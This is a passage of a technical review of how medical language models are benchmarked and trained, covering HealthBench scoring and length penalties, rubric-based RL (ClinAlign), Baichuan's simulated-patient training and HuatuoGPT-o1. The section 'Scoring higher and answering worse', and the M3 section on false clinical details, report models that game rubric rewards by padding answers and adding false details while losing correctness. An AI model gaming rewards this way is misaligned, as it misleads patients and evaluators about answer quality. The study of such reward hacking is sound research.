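OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. The company compared these decisions with doctors' using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Doctors marked 77% of criteria as met, so always answering "met" would score about 0.44. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, repeated the comparison on a sample of 3,000 graded answers and got 0.707.

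In their analysis of the doctors' disagreements, Borgohain and Mariathas cited agreement figures between doctors of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with a doctor about as well as another doctor does, which is a modest standard. Doctors disagreed most often about whether an answer sought missing information properly (30.0% of cases), and they disagreed about emergency referrals in 25.8% of cases. About 94% of all cases had only two graders, so most disagreements were ties.

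The comparison also covers only the 34 consensus criteria. GPT-4.1 may do better on the case-specific ones, since it is easier to check whether an answer mentions fluids than whether it is suitably cautious.

Even when a judge applies a criterion correctly, the criterion itself can be wrong. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes generating rubrics from clinical guidelines, objects that HealthBench's doctors chose and weighted their criteria without giving a transparent rationale or linking them to evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, reports a partial check, which did not cover the weights. A language model compared the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI test, with guidelines. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in a guideline and 28 contradicted one. The paper allows for an error rate of up to 3%, about the same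 as the share of contradictions. The objection to the process stands, but the process seems to have produced few plainly wrong criteria.

### HealthBench Professional and the length of answers

OpenAI published HealthBench Professional in April 2026 to test models on clinicians' own tasks, including consultations, documentation and medical research. In each of its 525 cases, a model writes the next reply in a conversation with a clinician (*InclusionMed*, 2026). About a third of the cases come from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

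According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. Doctors writing their own answers with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI built both the test and the highest-scoring system, and scoring by rubric may undervalue the way doctors write. In *WHBench* (2026), a women's health test, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500.

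A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so HealthBench Professional adjusts for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which presents a medical model, gives the formula:

adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2,000)

Here, s is the ordinary score on a scale from 0 to 1, and ℓ is the answer's length in characters. The constant c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional, and the report uses 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard. An answer of 4,000 characters therefore loses 5.9 percentage points on the first test and 15.7 on the second. An answer shorter than 2,000 characters gains points.

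The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, the medical model KMed-31B has an adjusted score of 25.3 and GPT-5.6-sol has 41.2. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700. Without the adjustment, KMed-31B would lead by roughly 42 to 39.

The choice of constant used to adjust for length also matters. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning raised the HealthBench score of Apertus-70B, a general model, by 10.0 points and lengthened its answers from about 3,250 characters to 5,060. Adjusting for length cut the gain to 4.6 points. On HealthBench Hard, the gentler length penalty reduced a 10.0-point gain to 6.0, and the steeper penalty from the KMed-31B report would have eliminated it.

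A fixed penalty per character applies equally to padding and useful warnings. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating models. Capping the length of the system's answers reduced their average on HealthBench Professional from 4,383 characters to 2,789. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the length-adjusted score rose by 1.1 points. The smaller length penalty alone would have raised it by 4.7 points, so the shorter answers must have lost content worth about 3.6 points. With a Gemini model as the judge, the score fell by 1.9 points.

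*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated its own adjustment by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers. Because it applied the adjustment from these two models to all ten in the test, it treats the adjusted scores only as a sensitivity check. Asking for more detail also changes an answer's content, not just its length.

### ClinAlign: from 7,034 rubrics to 119 principles

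HealthBench uses rubrics to test models, while Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, used them for training. They first tried supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5.1, given the rubric, wrote three answers to each of 3,000 HealthBench questions, and the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general model with 4 billion parameters, on these answers. Qwen's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 held-out questions fluctuated without lasting improvement.

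For its main experiment, ClinAlign collected 103,575 requests with paired answers from public preference datasets and used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical ones. Three doctors then chose the better answer in each pair. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, so any two doctors agreed about 70% of the time on average, much like InstructGPT's labelers. The doctors matched the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time.

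GPT-5.1 received each question, both answers and the doctors' majority choice, and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One doctor marked errors, vague wording and missing points, and a second doctor audited the changes. If the two disagreed, the rubric went back for another round. About three quarters of the rubrics needed one round, and none needed more than three.

The work took 111 doctors a total of 632 hours, or about 5.4 minutes per example, and cost $15,173. If the total covers the three preference labels as well as the two reviews, each task took a doctor only about a minute on average. A doctor can spot an obvious error in that time but would struggle to notice what a draft of up to 20 criteria leaves out.

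Correcting a rubric for every new question would still be expensive, so Lyu and colleagues looked for patterns in the finished rubrics. They sorted them by urgency, how much information was missing, whether the user was a professional, and which of 21 types of task was involved. Software grouped similar criteria, GPT-5.1 summarised each group in a sentence, and doctors edited the results into 119 principles. One principle for possible emergencies is to explain calmly how serious the situation could be, give the next steps in order, and specify when and where to seek care.

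GPT-5.1 classifies each new question, and the software retrieves the matching principles, 22.9 on average. GPT-5.1 then turns these into a rubric for that question. The researchers used this method to add 16,872 questions without asking doctors to review each one.

ClinAlign trained the models with GRPO, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. The judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of a sample of HealthBench judgements. The table gives scores in percent. LLMEval-Med is a separate medical test.

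| Model and training rubrics | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med, reasoning | LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts corrected by doctors | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |
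| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained | 15.0 | 46.8 | 54.9 | 67.0 |
| Rubrics from principles, more questions | 33.4 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 79.8 |

The larger model trained with ClinAlign narrowly beat OpenAI's o3 on HealthBench Hard (33.4% to 31.6%) and matched it on the full test. DeepSeek-R1, a much bigger open model, scored 15.1% on Hard. Baichuan-M2, a medical model similar in size to ClinAlign's that also learned from rubrics, scored 34.7%. GPT-5 had reached 46.2% the year before, so ClinAlign's score was good for a small model but not a record.

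Most of the improvement on HealthBench Hard came with the uncorrected draft rubrics, which raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 16.0 points. The doctors' corrections added another 1.7 points, which could be chance, and 4.1 points on the full HealthBench, which probably isn't. The corrections also lowered the safety score. The drafts already reflected doctors' preferences, so this comparison measures only the value of the editing. Rubrics written from the principles did about as well as the corrected ones, which supports Lyu and colleagues' claim that a modest amount of doctors' work can be reused widely.

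The principles can also help a model that has had no such training. The model classifies the question, writes a rubric from the matching principles and uses the rubric to revise its draft. Repeating this process improved HealthBench Hard scores for several models, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the training did little for multi-step reasoning. It improved creative writing much more, raising the larger model's score on a general test from 34.9 to 79.4. Medical knowledge cannot explain this gain. They attribute it to better instruction following, but it might also come from a fuller, more polished style that language-model judges rate highly. The paper reports neither answer lengths nor length-adjusted scores, which would have helped to distinguish between these two explanations.

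### Scoring higher and answering worse

The main objection to training on rubrics is that a model may learn to meet the listed criteria without giving better answers. Two studies from 2026 provide strong evidence that this happens.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions with rubrics, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then checked the judges' decisions.

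With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the points the model had newly earned, and by the end it rejected 65%. The weak judge gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, left the required point unstated or only touched on the topic. With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

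The problem remained even with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

The likely cause is that doctors can list what an answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. In these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content, compared with 76.1% and 22.5% in HealthBench. ClinAlign may have the same problem, since its drafting prompt required GPT-5.1 to write every criterion in "positive, additive form". However, a positive criterion can still require an answer to avoid something, and one of ClinAlign's principles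 is to avoid unnecessary digressions.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a standard rubric reward. Its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in verbose text.

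The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases to see how different changes affected the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size of change as a harmless paraphrase produced. Training a model on this reward would therefore encourage it to mention more things rather than get the central decision right.

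Both studies rely on language models to judge quality, and no doctor compared the final answers. The models used as judges came from several companies, though, and their judgements of the medical answers agreed in direction with and without the held-out criteria.

ClinAlign may have avoided the worst of this by stopping early. Its training usually levelled off within 20 updates, whereas the model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lost about 20 points on the consensus criteria over the first 50 updates and then declined further. ClinAlign's better safety scores on LLMEval-Med are also evidence against a similar collapse. A separate score on the consensus criteria would test this more directly, but Lyu and colleagues do not report one.

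### Proposed remedies

Mahmoud and colleagues found that better judges help, but these judges cost more to run. The group also offers a cheap way to decide when to stop training. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 updates of the point where the panel's score peaked, whereas the weak judge's reward did not show when to stop.

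Limiting answer length did not solve the problem in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but raised the score on the consensus criteria only from 26.0 to 27.1. Changing the weights did not help either. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model restored the score, but only because it kept the model from learning much.

Scoring criteria in groups worked better than scoring each one separately. The researchers' method, ProRubric, sorts a rubric into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it satisfies every criterion in that group. For the patient with the head injury, the emergency referral and the ban on ibuprofen could form one group, worth 7 + 6 = 13 points, and the explanation and the advice about company another, worth 8. Answer B, which only sends the patient to hospital, then scores 13/21, or 62%.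 Answer C, which omits the hospital, scores 8/21, or 38%, although it had beaten B under simple addition.

ProRubric also gives each group of criteria a condition that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the consensus criteria to 36.8 and the case-specific score to 35.0. Having the judge give one overall score based on the whole list worked about as well, at 36.7 and 34.9, and needs no grouping. Both methods left the model far below the 54.1 it scored on the consensus criteria before training, since an answer can still gain points by adding material that satisfies another group or raises the judge's overall score.

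Other groups are changing the rubrics or the scoring. ClinConsensus gives an answer no credit until it meets 10 of its 30 criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites criteria and adjusts their weights during training in response to the model's errors. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) borrows a statistical method from exam design. Models trained with this method gave shorter answers than those trained with ordinary GRPO in all 12 comparisons. One of them also scored slightly higher on HealthBench, 60.9 against 59.8, and that gain did not come from longer answers.

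Reinforcement learning may not be the best use of a rubric. ProRubric also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on example answers released with the same training questions. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3 on the consensus criteria, well above the untrained model, and did about as well on the case-specific criteria as the model trained with ProRubric's reinforcement learning. This contradicts ClinAlign's early trial, in which fine-tuning did not carry over to new questions, and suggests that the trial's 3,000 questions or GPT-5.1's answers to them were part of the reason. However, fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy on American medical exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric's reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

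## Baichuan-M2 to M4: practising consultations with simulated patients

A rubric scores one reply, but a doctor often needs many exchanges with a patient before giving any advice. Recorded consultations are poor material for practising these exchanges because they contain only the patient's answers to the questions the doctor asked. A model can learn to copy those questions, but if the doctor asked a patient with a cough about fever and the model asks about recent travel instead, the record has no answer, and there is no way to tell whether the question would have revealed anything useful.

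Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, addressed this by having its medical models practise on simulated patients, which can answer whatever the model asks. Between September 2025 and June 2026, it presented three models trained this way.

### Building the patient

*Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes the first of these models, which has 32 billion parameters. Each simulated patient had a two-part script. The medical part came from real, anonymised records and covered the main complaint, the course of the illness and earlier conditions. The psychological part gave the patient a social background and a personality based on the 16 Myers–Briggs types. For example, extroverted patients asked about treatments unprompted, and patients short of money resisted expensive ones.

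Large language models played these roles best but cost too much to run throughout training. Smaller ones revealed facts the doctor had not asked for, contradicted their scripts, and ended conversations too early or not at all. Baichuan therefore split the work among three components. One wrote the patient's replies in character, another checked them against the script, and the third determined when the consultation was over, for instance once the doctor had given a diagnosis.

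Facts that the simulated patient volunteers are particularly harmful in training. If a patient with malaria mentions a trip to the tropics in the first message, the model can reach the right diagnosis without learning to ask about travel.

The developers scored the simulator on withholding irrelevant private details, sticking to the medical record and staying in character. They compared it with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger general model. When they added the psychological part to DeepSeek's script, its simulated patient revealed more private details and followed the record less closely. Baichuan's smaller simulator stayed in character without losing much on the other two scores. All three scores compare the simulated patient with its script rather than with a real patient.

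### Rubrics for a conversation in progress

Doctors cannot write a rubric in advance for an unpredictable conversation, so Baichuan trained a second model to write rubrics as needed. Medical experts chose what the rubrics should cover, picked suitable criteria from a language model's drafts, and gave each a weight between −10 and 10. A language model then expanded these examples into a larger training set.

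On 100 cases, the generator's criteria matched the experts' choices 92.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 judged the matches, counting two criteria as a match if they belonged to the same dimension, such as treatment. A criterion requiring one drug could therefore match a criterion requiring another. The result shows that the generator usually covers the dimensions experts would choose, but it is weak evidence that its criteria are medically correct.

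Before reinforcement learning, M2 went through continued pretraining on medical text and then SFT on 2 million examples, about a fifth of them medical. Reinforcement learning had three stages:

- **Questions with definite answers.** The reward came from checking the model's answer against the known one. This improved reasoning about complex cases more than factual recall.
- **Open-ended single requests.** A language model scored the answers by rubric. To discourage padding, good answers earned a bonus of 4/√length, which is 0.2 for 400 tokens and 0.1 for 1,600.
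- **Simulated consultations.** The model talked to simulated patients and earned rewards for its replies.

The length bonus applied only when the answers to a request were good enough. The paper's text puts the cut-off at the 80th percentile of their scores, but its formula computes the 20th, so it is unclear whether the bonus went to the best fifth or to all but the worst fifth. On a sample of HealthBench questions, answers became shorter while their scores kept rising.

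In the last stage, the training program took part of a conversation between the model and a simulated patient, and the generator wrote a rubric for that point. If the patient had just mentioned a tight chest, the rubric might give points for asking whether the pain spreads to the arm. The model then wrote several versions of its next reply, and GRPO made the high-scoring ones more likely. Baichuan left out the KL penalty to avoid limiting the reward, and discarded conversations in which the patient repeated itself or started acting as the doctor.

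This only partly solves the problem with recorded dialogues. The simulated patient allows conversations that appear in no record, but each question is rewarded for matching the rubric, and the patient's answer comes too late to affect the score. A question missing from the rubric earns little, even if it would have revealed the diagnosis. The developers planned to train later models on complete consultations.

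### What M2 could do

M2 scored 60.1 on HealthBench and 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, where only GPT-5 did better at the time. Among the models compared, it also ranked first for seeking missing context. These results do not show that the simulated patients helped, because the developers compared M2 with other companies' models and not with a version of M2 trained without simulated patients. Models also write only one reply per HealthBench conversation.

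In another comparison, medical experts judged answers to 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals. They preferred M2 to gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open model, in 67% of judgements of communication but only 34% of judgements of safety. Even on safety, they preferred M2 more often than gpt-oss-120B. The cases averaged 3,000 characters and came with the facts already collected, so this comparison did not test how well the models question patients either.

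*ClinicalMC* (2026), an outside benchmark that follows patients through several stages of care, suggests that M2 diagnosed much better once the information was available than when it had to work out what to look for. On the English cases, M2 scored 80.2 for the final diagnosis but 24.8 for the preliminary one, and it named only 25.5% of the expected examinations.

### M3: a reward for each part of the consultation

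*Baichuan-M3* (2026) presents a model with 235 billion parameters, about seven times as many as M2. Its simulated patients were simpler and somewhat less realistic than M2's, although Baichuan had presented realism as a strength of M2. Patients who took the initiative had made consultations erratic and hard to reproduce, so the new ones only answered questions. To keep some disorder, a quarter of the training consultations began with a prewritten fragment in which the patient interrupts with a question, often an anxious one. This fragment was left out of the simulator's input, because the simulator would have started to imitate the talkative patient.

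M3 practised the consultation in four parts: questioning the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and making the final diagnosis. Each part had its own reward. A conversation moved on to the next part only if it scored above a threshold, so that the model did not practise diagnosing from a poor history.

If GRPO gives all the turns of a consultation a single reward, it makes every question in a successful consultation more likely, including the pointless ones. When the developers tried this, the model collected more of the required information but also repeated itself more. Penalising the whole consultation for repetition fixed that, but the questions stopped following logically from one another.

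M3's method, called SPAR, penalises the individual exchange instead. The advantage of exchange j is

Aⱼ = (γⱼ · R − μ) / σ

where R is the reward for the whole consultation, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group before any penalties. The factor γⱼ is 1 for an exchange without faults, about 0.9 for a stiffly worded one and about 0.1 for a repeated question.

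Suppose four consultations about the same case score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. In the best consultation, a faultless exchange has an advantage of (0.8 − 0.6)/0.14, or about 1.4. A repeated question has an advantage of (0.08 − 0.6)/0.14, or about −3.7, so training makes it much less likely even though it occurred in the best consultation. A stiffly worded question still has a positive advantage of about 0.8. As the model improves and the consultations score more alike, the standard deviation shrinks and small faults affect the advantage more.

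In an ablation with GPT-5 as the judge, SPAR reduced repetition while keeping the questions logically connected. This ablation is better evidence for a training method than anything reported for M2, because all the versions compared started from the same model.

### Penalising false statements

*Baichuan-M3* reports that M2's rubric rewards had a side effect. Once the model met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details that could raise its score slightly, and some of these details were false. Baichuan responded in part by adding criteria that targeted faults in the model's recent answers. Experts approved each criterion, and the program dropped it once the model's answers no longer had that fault.

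The other remedy was a fact-checker. One model splits an answer into separate claims, and another searches medical sources and marks each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. The reward then becomes

R = R_task − λ · F

Here R_task is the rubric score, from 0 to 1, and F is the share of claims marked refuted or uncertain, with more weight on claims central to the answer. The factor λ rises with the rubric score, from about 0.01 when R_task is 0.75 to 0.5 at 0.85 and 0.99 at 0.95, so the penalty for these claims stays small until the model has learned to answer well.

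Under this formula, an answer with a lower rubric score can earn a higher reward even when it is no more truthful. For example, if two answers both have F = 0.3 and their rubric scores are 0.8 and 0.9, their rewards are 0.78 and 0.62 respectively, so training favours the first. Below a rubric score of 0.75, false statements barely reduce the reward.

The fact-checking still worked well overall, as an ablation shows.

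| Model | HealthBench | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| M3 without the fact penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The penalty roughly halved the share of refuted claims and lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. A fixed penalty, the same for good and bad answers, also reduced false statements but lowered the score sharply.

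Baichuan's "hallucination rate" is the percentage of claims that were refuted plus half the percentage that were uncertain, which gives 3.5% for M3. At M3's rate of refuted claims, an answer containing 40 claims would include one refuted claim on average. The measurement used a more careful version of the fact-checker that had supplied M3's training reward. GPT-5.2 had slightly fewer refuted claims than M3, even though it had not been trained with this checker.

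During training, the checker saved time by reusing its verdicts on similar claims. The developers acknowledge that it could treat two claims as equivalent when they differed slightly in dosage, and a small difference in dosage may be all that makes a medical claim wrong.

### M4: first visits and follow-ups

Baichuan and a group at Tsinghua University released the technical report *Baichuan-M4* in June 2026. M4 is meant to look after patients over several visits. It keeps a long-term record of each patient, searches the medical literature and reads images such as X-rays.

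A new version of SPAR rewards particular passages of a consultation, such as the point where the model recognises a risk. It also rewards shorter consultations, but only if the medical quality reaches a set level, since the model could otherwise gain by skipping important questions. Training began with first visits and then mixed in follow-ups, where the model must combine old records with new symptoms. The report includes no ablations of these changes.

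According to the company's announcement, reported by 杨 (2026) in *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4*, M4 scored 68.6 on HealthBench, over 10 points ahead of second-place GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 must therefore have scored below 58.6, although Baichuan had earlier measured 63.3 for the older GPT-5.2. The two measurements may have used different settings, and M4's lead looks about half as large against GPT-5.2's score.

M4's hallucination rate was 3.3%, compared with 3.8% for GPT-5.5 and 6.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. That is a small improvement on M3's 3.5%.

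The announcement describes M4 as able to carry out continuous care independently, but the technical report defines "clinical-grade" as ready for use under a doctor's supervision. The report warns that M4 may miss urgent conditions and should not be the sole basis for emergency triage. It also rules out using the model's output directly for a final diagnosis or a prescription.

### Ten rounds about a painful foot

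One case in the announcement shows what the training is meant to produce. A user with foot pain late at night answered ten rounds of questions from M4 about which toe hurt, how long the pain had lasted, whether there had been an injury, whether the user had been drinking, and whether earlier blood tests had shown high uric acid. M4 gave acute gout as the suspected diagnosis, recommended a rheumatology clinic and summarised the history on a card. A doctor at the hospital questioned the patient again, examined them and confirmed gout.

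The questions are well chosen because gout typically strikes the joint of the big toe, an injury would suggest a sprain or fracture, and alcohol and high uric acid both make gout more likely. A model that only listed causes of foot pain, as ChatGPT did for stomach ache in HuatuoGPT's example, would have left the user to work out which one applied. Under a reward like M3's, each new piece of relevant history raises the score for the consultation, while asking about the injury again would count against that exchange.

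The summary does not mention fever, which would suggest an infected joint, an emergency that can look like gout. M4 may have asked about fever in one of the rounds that the announcement leaves out. The company also chose the case, and one success does not show how often M4 sends people to the wrong clinic or reassures someone who needs urgent care.

### A test that the company built

Baichuan developed SCAN-bench with more than 150 doctors to measure this kind of questioning. The benchmark is modelled on the practical exams in which medical students examine actors. According to the announcement, M4 scored 79.0 for first visits and 74.7 for follow-ups, well ahead of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

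*Baichuan-M3* describes an earlier version of the test, which had 303 cases, each with a checklist of about 29 facts that the doctor should establish. The model questioned a simulated patient, and GPT-4.1 checked which items the model had covered. The model then ordered tests and made a diagnosis. M3 scored 74.9 for questioning, and GPT-5.2 scored 62.5. Hospital doctors with at least five years' experience scored more than 20 points below M3. On items about safety risks, M3 scored 75.8 and the doctors scored 40.1.

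Checklist scoring favours thoroughness. A doctor who recognises the illness after 12 well-chosen questions may leave more than half of the items uncovered, while a model can keep asking questions without tiring. The test marks about half of the items as critical, which should reduce this effect. M3 also beat the doctors on the final diagnosis, so its lead does not come only from asking more questions.

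The greater problem is that Baichuan's idea of a good consultation shaped both the training and the exam. M3 had practised with simulated patients and earned rewards for covering the points in a rubric, and the exam also used a simulated patient and a list of points. None of its competitors had prepared for that format. The doctors' involvement makes the checklists medically sensible but does not remove this advantage. A high score on SCAN-bench is good evidence that the training achieved what Baichuan wanted, but weaker evidence that M4 would beat its competitors on a test designed by someone else.

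OpenAI designed HealthBench, so it provides a partial independent check. On this benchmark, M3 improved on M2 most clearly in seeking and using context, which its developers attribute to the consultation training. But M3 was also a far larger model, which may explain some of the improvement.

### ResidencyRL: one reward for the whole visit

Google researchers also trained a model in simulated clinics. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) started from Gemini 3.5 Flash and trained it on about 57,000 invented cases. The same model played the patients, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the results. A consultation could run to 60 turns, after which the model submitted a diagnosis, a treatment plan and clinical notes. Training used GRPO, with one reward for the entire visit.

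A third of the positive reward depended on the treatment plan and two ninths on the diagnosis. History-taking, communication, notes and conversational style each counted for one ninth. Serious failures, such as missing a warning sign, lost as many points as a perfect consultation could gain. Visits of 30 turns or more also lost points, because the model otherwise asked about every possible symptom.

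Some simulated patients had to hide an important fact until the model asked exactly the right question. In a sample case, a woman with swollen lips said only that she took "a blood pressure pill". The model asked for its name and learned that she had started lisinopril two weeks earlier. It correctly identified the drug, which can cause dangerous swelling, as the cause and sent her to an emergency department.

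In the same conversation, the model often asked two questions at once, but the simulator was instructed to answer only the first. The patient therefore never said whether relatives had had similar swelling, which could point to a hereditary cause, and the model did not ask again. Cancer specialists who reviewed other consultations noticed the same habit and thought it might overwhelm patients.

The table compares the trained model with the original Gemini 3.5 Flash. The first three rows come from the researchers' own test with deliberately difficult patients, and the others come from outside benchmarks.

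| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| AgentClinic, exam-style cases | 81.4% | 85.6% |
| AgentClinic, cases from hospital records | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| CRAFT-MD, diagnosis from a complete case | 81.3% | 84.5% |
| CRAFT-MD, diagnosis after questioning the patient | 58.1% | 62.8% |

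Training greatly improved the model's questioning on the researchers' own test, although it still missed a warning sign in almost a third of difficult cases. The model also improved on all the outside benchmarks, but none of these gains was statistically significant on its own.

The CRAFT-MD rows cover the same cases in two conditions: the model either has all the facts from the start or has to question the patient. Before training, its accuracy was 23.2 points lower when it had to ask questions, and after training it was still 21.7 points lower. Practice in simulated clinics therefore did little to close the gap, and most of the improvement also appeared when the model had all the facts from the start.

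Clinicians compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model was which, and preferred the trained model in 87.6% of cases. They saw the clearest difference in how thoroughly it gathered information. They mostly rated the two models equal on factual accuracy.

Liévin and colleagues criticise Baichuan for rewarding fragments or stages of a consultation when the outcome depends on all of it. Their results show that training on the whole visit can work, but they did not test their model against M2 or M3, so it is unclear which approach works better. In Baichuan's ablation, using a single reward led to repeated questions. ResidencyRL includes a check for repetition in its reward to guard against this.

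### How simulated patients differ from real ones

The clinicians in the ResidencyRL study judged 99 of 100 simulated cases realistic. *The Average Patient* (2026), however, found that psychiatric patients simulated by 17 language models varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people with the same total score on a symptom questionnaire. On most questionnaires, the simulated patients reported nearly every symptom at a middling level.

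Both findings can be true, because each conversation can seem real even if the patients as a group are too similar. A real person with depression may sleep very badly but have a normal appetite. A model that has practised only on average patients could learn to associate depression with a little of every symptom and be slow to recognise uneven cases like this one.

Larger models and more detailed personas did not make the simulated patients as varied as real ones, but giving them real symptom profiles helped. This supports Baichuan's use of hospital records rather than wholly invented cases. But a record contains what a doctor wrote down, and the patient may have described the problem quite differently or not mentioned it until a later visit.

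Other studies criticise how simulated patients talk. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) faults earlier simulators for treating patients as generic sources of answers, with no individual way of speaking. M3's passive patients roughly fit this description. *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) describes an "empathy gap" in earlier evaluations, in which medical learners found the dialogue fluent but the relationship unlike one with a real patient. A model may therefore get less practice at calming a frightened person than at extracting facts.

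The reliability of the patients' answers may matter more. Baichuan checks its simulated patients against their scripts, so a relevant question nearly always gets a true answer. Real patients forget, guess and confuse one pill with another, and doctors often test a doubtful answer by asking again in different words. M3's heavy penalty for repeated questions could discourage this. ResidencyRL includes patients who play down their symptoms or deceive the doctor, but they made up only about 2% of its training mixture.

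These differences are hard to measure. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated patients with human actors, because privacy rules make conversations with real patients hard to obtain. Actors also work from a script, so a simulator could match them closely and still be more orderly than real patients.

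## HuatuoGPT-o1 and HuatuoGPT-3: from checkable answers to reinforcement learning alone

Rubrics and simulated patients both depend on a language model to judge quality. Exam questions need much less judgement because they come with answers, so a program can reward a model for answering correctly. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. The HuatuoGPT team used one in December 2024 to train HuatuoGPT-o1, which reasons at length before it answers. For HuatuoGPT-3, in October 2026, the team combined verifiable rewards with rubrics and dropped supervised fine-tuning.

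### Exam questions without the options

OpenAI's o1 drew attention to reinforcement learning as a way to improve reasoning. Most attempts to copy it used mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* applied the idea to medicine.

The developers started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from the exam collections MedQA and MedMCQA. They removed short questions, questions that three small language models all answered correctly, and questions with more than one defensible answer. GPT-4o then rewrote the rest without the answer options and gave each a short reference answer, producing 40,000 problems.

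A model that guesses among four options earns the reward a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. Removing the options makes lucky guesses much rarer.

It also makes checking harder, since one condition can have several names. One problem describes a man with a weak, enlarged heart and an irregular rhythm without P waves, and its reference answer is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia". Atrial fibrillation fits the description and is a type of supraventricular tachycardia, but exact text matching would reject it. The developers therefore had GPT-4o compare each answer with the reference. In a hand-checked sample of 200 verdicts, GPT-4o was right 96.5% of the time on answers from the first stage of training and 94.5% on answers from the second, while text matching was right 70.5% and 74.5% of the time.

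### Searching for reasoning that reaches the answer

The developers used half of the problems to create examples for SFT. GPT-4o reasoned about each problem and gave an answer. If the answer was wrong, it continued with a randomly chosen strategy: try a new approach, return to an earlier step, check the conclusion, or correct the reasoning. The search restarted after three unsuccessful continuations, and the developers discarded a problem after three failed searches. GPT-4o then rewrote each successful search, including the false starts, as one train of thought with words such as "hmm" and "wait".

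During the search, the prompt stated that GPT-4o's last conclusion was false. A model answering a real question gets no such warning, so it has to learn from the examples when to recheck a conclusion as well as how to correct it.

The other half of the problems was used for reinforcement learning with PPO. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0.1, and a response without reasoning 0. The small reward for wrong answers encouraged the model to keep reasoning on problems it could not yet solve.

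### What the checkable reward added

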